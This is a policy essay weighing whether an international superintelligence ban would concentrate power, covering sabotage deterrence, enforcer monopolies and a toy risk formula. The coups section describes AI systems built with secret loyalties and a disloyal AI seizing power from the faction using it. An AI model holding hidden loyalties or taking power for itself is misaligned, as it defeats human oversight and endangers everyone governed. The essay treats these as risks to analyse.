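The objection is that this strategy deliberately creates the concentration of power that its off switches are supposed to control. The organization would have the most chips and the most capable AI, which it would be allowed to use only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences. If its leaders or a host government ignored those limits, everyone else would depend on the switches, and the organization's AI would make it the most likely to find a flaw in them. Bombing would still be possible, but unattractive if the host had nuclear weapons.

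### Threats of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on deterrence instead of shared control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states don't bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage would start with spying and cyberattacks and might end with missile strikes on data centres. The standoff requires no treaty, inspectorate or special chips, although the paper also recommends agreed rules to make it less dangerous.

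Sabotage is attractive for enforcing an AI ban because it doesn't depend on anyone's vote. MIRI's agreement already authorizes protective attacks, and its drafters think the threat deters cheating more effectively if the chips are in known places. Aarne and Petrie regard a mutual veto over chips as a "less explosive" version of the same standoff. In both cases, one side needs the other's tolerance to train a model, but permission withdrawn under the veto is easier to restore than a bombed building.

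Sabotage only works if B finds the project in time. B would have months to respond to a large, open breakout, but A's classified site could pass the ban's limit in three days. By the time B had noticed, checked the evidence and chosen a target, A could have copied the model to another building. The threat of sabotage therefore restrains a large, visible race far better than a covert project, which an enforcer's privileges make easier to hide.

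Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium, and 15 years later both countries bombed its nuclear plants. A training run may recover even faster than a centrifuge hall, since developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one.

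The threat is also least useful to the countries that most need protection from an enforcer. B might be able to damage A's data centres and survive A's response, but a country with no missiles and few skilled hackers can't make that threat, so it would gain more from holding one of five keys.

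## Would a ban concentrate power more than no ban?

An AI ban that lasted a few years and bound its enforcers would probably concentrate power less than an unrestrained race, but a ban that two governments ran for decades could easily concentrate it more. The answer also depends on what would have happened without a ban, since a race could end with one company or government in control.

### How a ban could create a monopoly

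Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues against a ban in Shapira's recorded debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He says researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. So some group would need permission to do that work during the ban, he argues, and that group would have "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel".

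A ban could lead to a monopoly even if it exempted nobody. When several companies sell similar models, a customer who distrusts one can switch to another, and no company can keep a useful method to itself for long. A successful ban removes those competitors. It also concentrates chips in fewer buildings and gives the enforcers copies of developers' code. Once the law forbids people to publish dangerous methods, officials can refuse to discuss a laboratory's work and say, perhaps truthfully, that they are obeying the ban.

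Max Tegmark, the MIT professor on the other side of the debate, would have a regulator set safety standards, as it does for medicines, and let any company that met them go ahead, so the regulator wouldn't pick a winner. Ball replies that this is a licensing system rather than a ban. Licensing would certainly leave more room for competition. But a company may have to experiment on powerful models to learn how to meet the standards, so someone would still have to decide who could run the experiments.

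Carlsmith suggests in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that licensing might work inside one country, much as the American aviation regulator certifies planes without building any. (He works at Anthropic but speaks for himself.) He sees no neutral body that could do the same job internationally. If American developers sent their safety evidence to an international agency with Chinese staff, the US government would expect the methods it revealed to reach the Chinese government. The governments could share all their methods, but the country in the lead would be very reluctant to. They might instead pool their work in a single project, or the stronger side might impose its terms, and either would leave fewer independent developers.

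The end of a ban could be dangerous too. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that a pause makes it more likely that one AI, or a handful, will suddenly pull far ahead. Unused chips and ideas would presumably accumulate during the pause, so whoever restarted first could gain a large lead before others caught up.

### One dominant state

Carlsmith worries most about plans in which one country or coalition gains overwhelming military strength from AI and uses it to restrain everyone else. He describes a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI, slow its adversaries down and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Such a plan relies on the enforcer's superior AI to make the ban work, so the enforcer can't give it up. Carlsmith thinks this is dangerous even if the coalition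 is democratic.

Other critics fear that a ban would give China a monopoly. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that this would happen if the West alone stopped development. That is a good reason to include China in a ban, but it is a weak objection to any ban that does. The article's own remedy, a benevolent superintelligence that would "neutralize rogue AIs" and enforce global standards, also seems to give one enforcer a monopoly.

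An agreement between the United States and China makes dominance by either one less likely, as long as both keep to it. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead in AI. That is a real loss for the United States, but a smaller gap between the two countries also makes it harder for either to dictate to the other.

### Two governments and everyone else

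The rest of the world would then face a duopoly. Under Article I of the November agreement, only parties may own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Countries that joined might get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, while those that refused could face sanctions. Most governments would have to choose between accepting rules they couldn't amend and losing access to advanced chips.

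India faced a similar choice over the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed out. But it already had a reactor, supplied by Canada, that later made the plutonium for its first bomb test, whereas no country outside the leading group can make advanced AI chips alone. Exclusion might also do more harm than it did in the nuclear case. A state without nuclear weapons can still develop its own medicines and industrial machinery, but if the best AI eventually did most of the world's inventing, states without it would depend on the two leaders for all kinds of new technology.

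But outsiders don't have much control without a ban either. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by switching them off for everybody. One government had cut foreign users off from some of the world's best AI without a treaty or a vote by other countries.

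People outside the two leading countries disagree about what to do. The Australian article argues that the AI race has too many participants for any one regulator to command, and recommends focusing on controlling the most dangerous uses. Many British and Canadian lawmakers want binding limits on AI itself. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe AI will cause extinction might still support a ban to stop another country from seeking military supremacy.

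### A faction with a secret project

A few people inside one government could also hold the monopoly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Leaders would no longer need that cooperation if AI systems loyal only to them replaced the soldiers and officials. The head of an AI project might also build secret loyalties into its systems that would become apparent only after the armed forces had deployed them. Or a few officials might get exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

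A ban would prevent most of this if everyone obeyed it, because the plotters would have no sufficiently advanced AI. But if one ministry secretly broke the ban, its exclusive access would be more dangerous than without a ban, since nobody else in the country could lawfully have a model as good. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share frontier systems with several institutions and that governments buy critical systems from independent suppliers. Neither is possible if the only frontier model is at A's classified site and its existence is secret.

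Foreign rivals offer a country little protection against a faction within it. Suppose a group in country A's defence ministry has trained the model and country B has one that is just as good. B can defend itself, but A's parliament and courts have no comparable model. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that an American president couldn't realistically use the nuclear arsenal to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic political struggles too.

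Company executives could do much the same without a ban, by hiding loyalties in their models or keeping the best ones for themselves. They would probably face more domestic competitors than a secret government project would, but they could also start much sooner because no ban would have interrupted their work.

### The reply from MIRI's authors

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their plan would enable authoritarianism. If nobody stops the race, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with government agencies and with very little public oversight. "Perhaps 1-10 individuals" would then control it, and they might have unrivalled economic, military or technological power. A ban would prevent this and give governments time to create institutions that could handle the technology.

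They concede that an authoritarian government could benefit from parts of the agreement, including the centralized AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They still think the race is much riskier. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and controls shared among several countries. They also say world leaders might refuse to lift the ban until they had dealt with the concentration of power.

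*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, adds that governments can already ban dangerous technology, such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would give them little new power. This is right about legal powers, but an inspector at a nerve-gas plant learns little that a great power wants, whereas an AI inspector could learn better training methods and pass them to their own government. The page also stresses that the treaty would forbid governments themselves to build superintelligence. That is true of the treaty's text, but it helps only if governments obey it.

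### Is it a fair comparison?

The reply compares a ban that works, in which governments obey the rules and spend the time building safeguards, with a race that goes badly, in which a company escapes almost all oversight. But the race could go better, with a competent regulator and several companies selling models of similar ability. The ban could also go worse, if A trains at its classified site and vetoes the inspection.

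Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing a captured ban with a healthy market. But Wiblin reports that Ball also worries about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion. A company that size might be harder for a government to restrain than any that exists now.

The figure of one to ten people is a guess, and Scher and colleagues give no calculation for it. The June 2026 suspension suggests that a government would probably step in before a handful of executives had that much power, but the government might then take the model for itself. Kokotajlo fears that armies of brilliant AIs could end up under "a few CEOs, or maybe one president".

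Without a ban, many developers would not necessarily keep competing for long, because the winner of a race could dominate the others. Carlsmith gives an example of a race between two countries that ends in either extinction or a world order dominated by the winner. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if the first country wins and 60 per cent if its rival does. If both hold back, the risk falls to 10 per cent and neither gets everything it wants. Carlsmith made up the numbers to show that two countries might both prefer restraint.

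### Can anyone control superintelligence?

Both the objection and the reply are about an AI that its builders can control. The ten people Scher and colleagues describe would have unrivalled power only "if someone manages to develop an aligned superintelligence", and Ball's cartel would also need to know how to align its AI. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that every group in the world is very far from knowing how to do this.

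If that is right, an unrestrained race kills everyone, no matter who wins. A ban would then be worth a considerable risk that its enforcers monopolized the weaker systems they could control, because a country can recover from a monopoly, at least in principle.

If AI turns out to be easy to control, the ban loses its main justification, and its effect on the concentration of power matters much more. Ball doesn't rule out a catastrophe but considers it less likely than Tegmark does, so he can reasonably accept less risk of a cartel than MIRI would.

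Control might also be possible but unreliable. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* expects that plotters would make it very easy for a disloyal AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust it to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. A faction that tried for a monopoly could therefore lose control altogether, whether it worked for a company or an enforcer.

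### How long would the ban last?

The ban that Scher and colleagues propose might last decades. They think a five-year halt could reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. Carlsmith expects a large coalition could make limits on computing power work for at least a few years. He is much less confident that they would work for decades, because governments can't easily check whether others are secretly improving their AI methods.

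Governments may also extend a ban they meant to be short. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

A longer ban gives its enforcers more opportunities to abuse it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an enforcer uses the ban to gain a monopoly. The chance that this happens at some point is about 5 per cent over five years and 26 per cent over thirty. But a longer ban also gives governments more time to build safeguards for when development resumes. If *T* is the length of the ban in years and *m* is the chance that the later race ends in a monopoly, the total risk of a monopoly is:

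1 − 0.99ᵀ × (1 − *m*)

Suppose a race starting today has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a monopoly, and preparation during a ban would cut this to 20 per cent after five years or 10 per cent after thirty. Including the risk that the ban authority itself monopolizes AI, the total risk is 24 per cent with a five-year ban and 33 per cent with a thirty-year one. The short ban is therefore safer than racing now, while the long ban is slightly riskier.

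MIRI's argument about buying time therefore depends on somebody using the time well. If governments did nothing during the five-year ban and *m* stayed at 30 per cent, the ban would raise the total risk to 33 per cent. Controls on the enforcers matter even more in a long ban. If these controls cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the total risk for the thirty-year ban would fall to 15 per cent, half the risk of racing now.

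All these percentages are invented, and the formula leaves out extinction. It also assumes the ban ends in an orderly way. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of someone else's covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the United States or China abandoned the agreement, other countries would have little time to prepare, and the enforcers would already have most of the chips.

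### How many rivals would stay close?

A race is less likely to produce a monopoly if several developers stay close to the lead. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too, they expected the next closest developer to need a couple of years to catch up.

The suspension of Anthropic's models is some newer evidence that the field was crowded in 2026. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Anthropic said the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and a single vulnerability doesn't measure overall ability. Still, the government evidently couldn't remove the danger by stopping one company.

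Rivals that are now close to the leader may fall behind. Kokotajlo said in July 2026 that Chinese progress mostly piggybacks on American progress, so a leader that stopped revealing its methods and releasing its best models might widen its lead. His median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. After that, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does today.

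Counting companies can also understate how concentrated power is. Five American companies with equally good models may compete for customers at home but be closer to a single supplier for a foreign government, since Washington can order any of them to stop supplying it.

The table repeats the calculation for three starting risks. As before, it assumes that there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an enforcer gains a monopoly, and that preparation reduces the risk of the later race by a third in five years and by two-thirds in thirty.

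| If there is no ban | Risk of monopoly with no ban | With a five-year ban | With a thirty-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rivals stay close | 15% | 14% | 30% |
| A few rivals stay close | 30% | 24% | 33% |
| One developer pulls far ahead | 60% | 43% | 41% |

If many developers would remain close rivals without a ban, a short ban makes almost no difference to the risk of a monopoly, while a long one doubles it. If one developer is about to pull far ahead, either ban reduces that risk. Critics who see many close rivals and defenders who expect one developer to pull far ahead could therefore agree about how bans work and still disagree about whether a ban would concentrate power.

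Some people who want many competing developers would not restrain the AI race, and Mindplex wants it to go faster. Kokotajlo also calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible", but he thinks preventing one requires an international agreement. Plan A would hold the leaders back long enough for others to catch up, and each country would regulate its own companies while the other countries checked that it did. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors see only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of Plan A or something like it happening. An unrestrained race needs no such agreement, but nothing in it would stop the leader from widening its lead once AI does most of the research.
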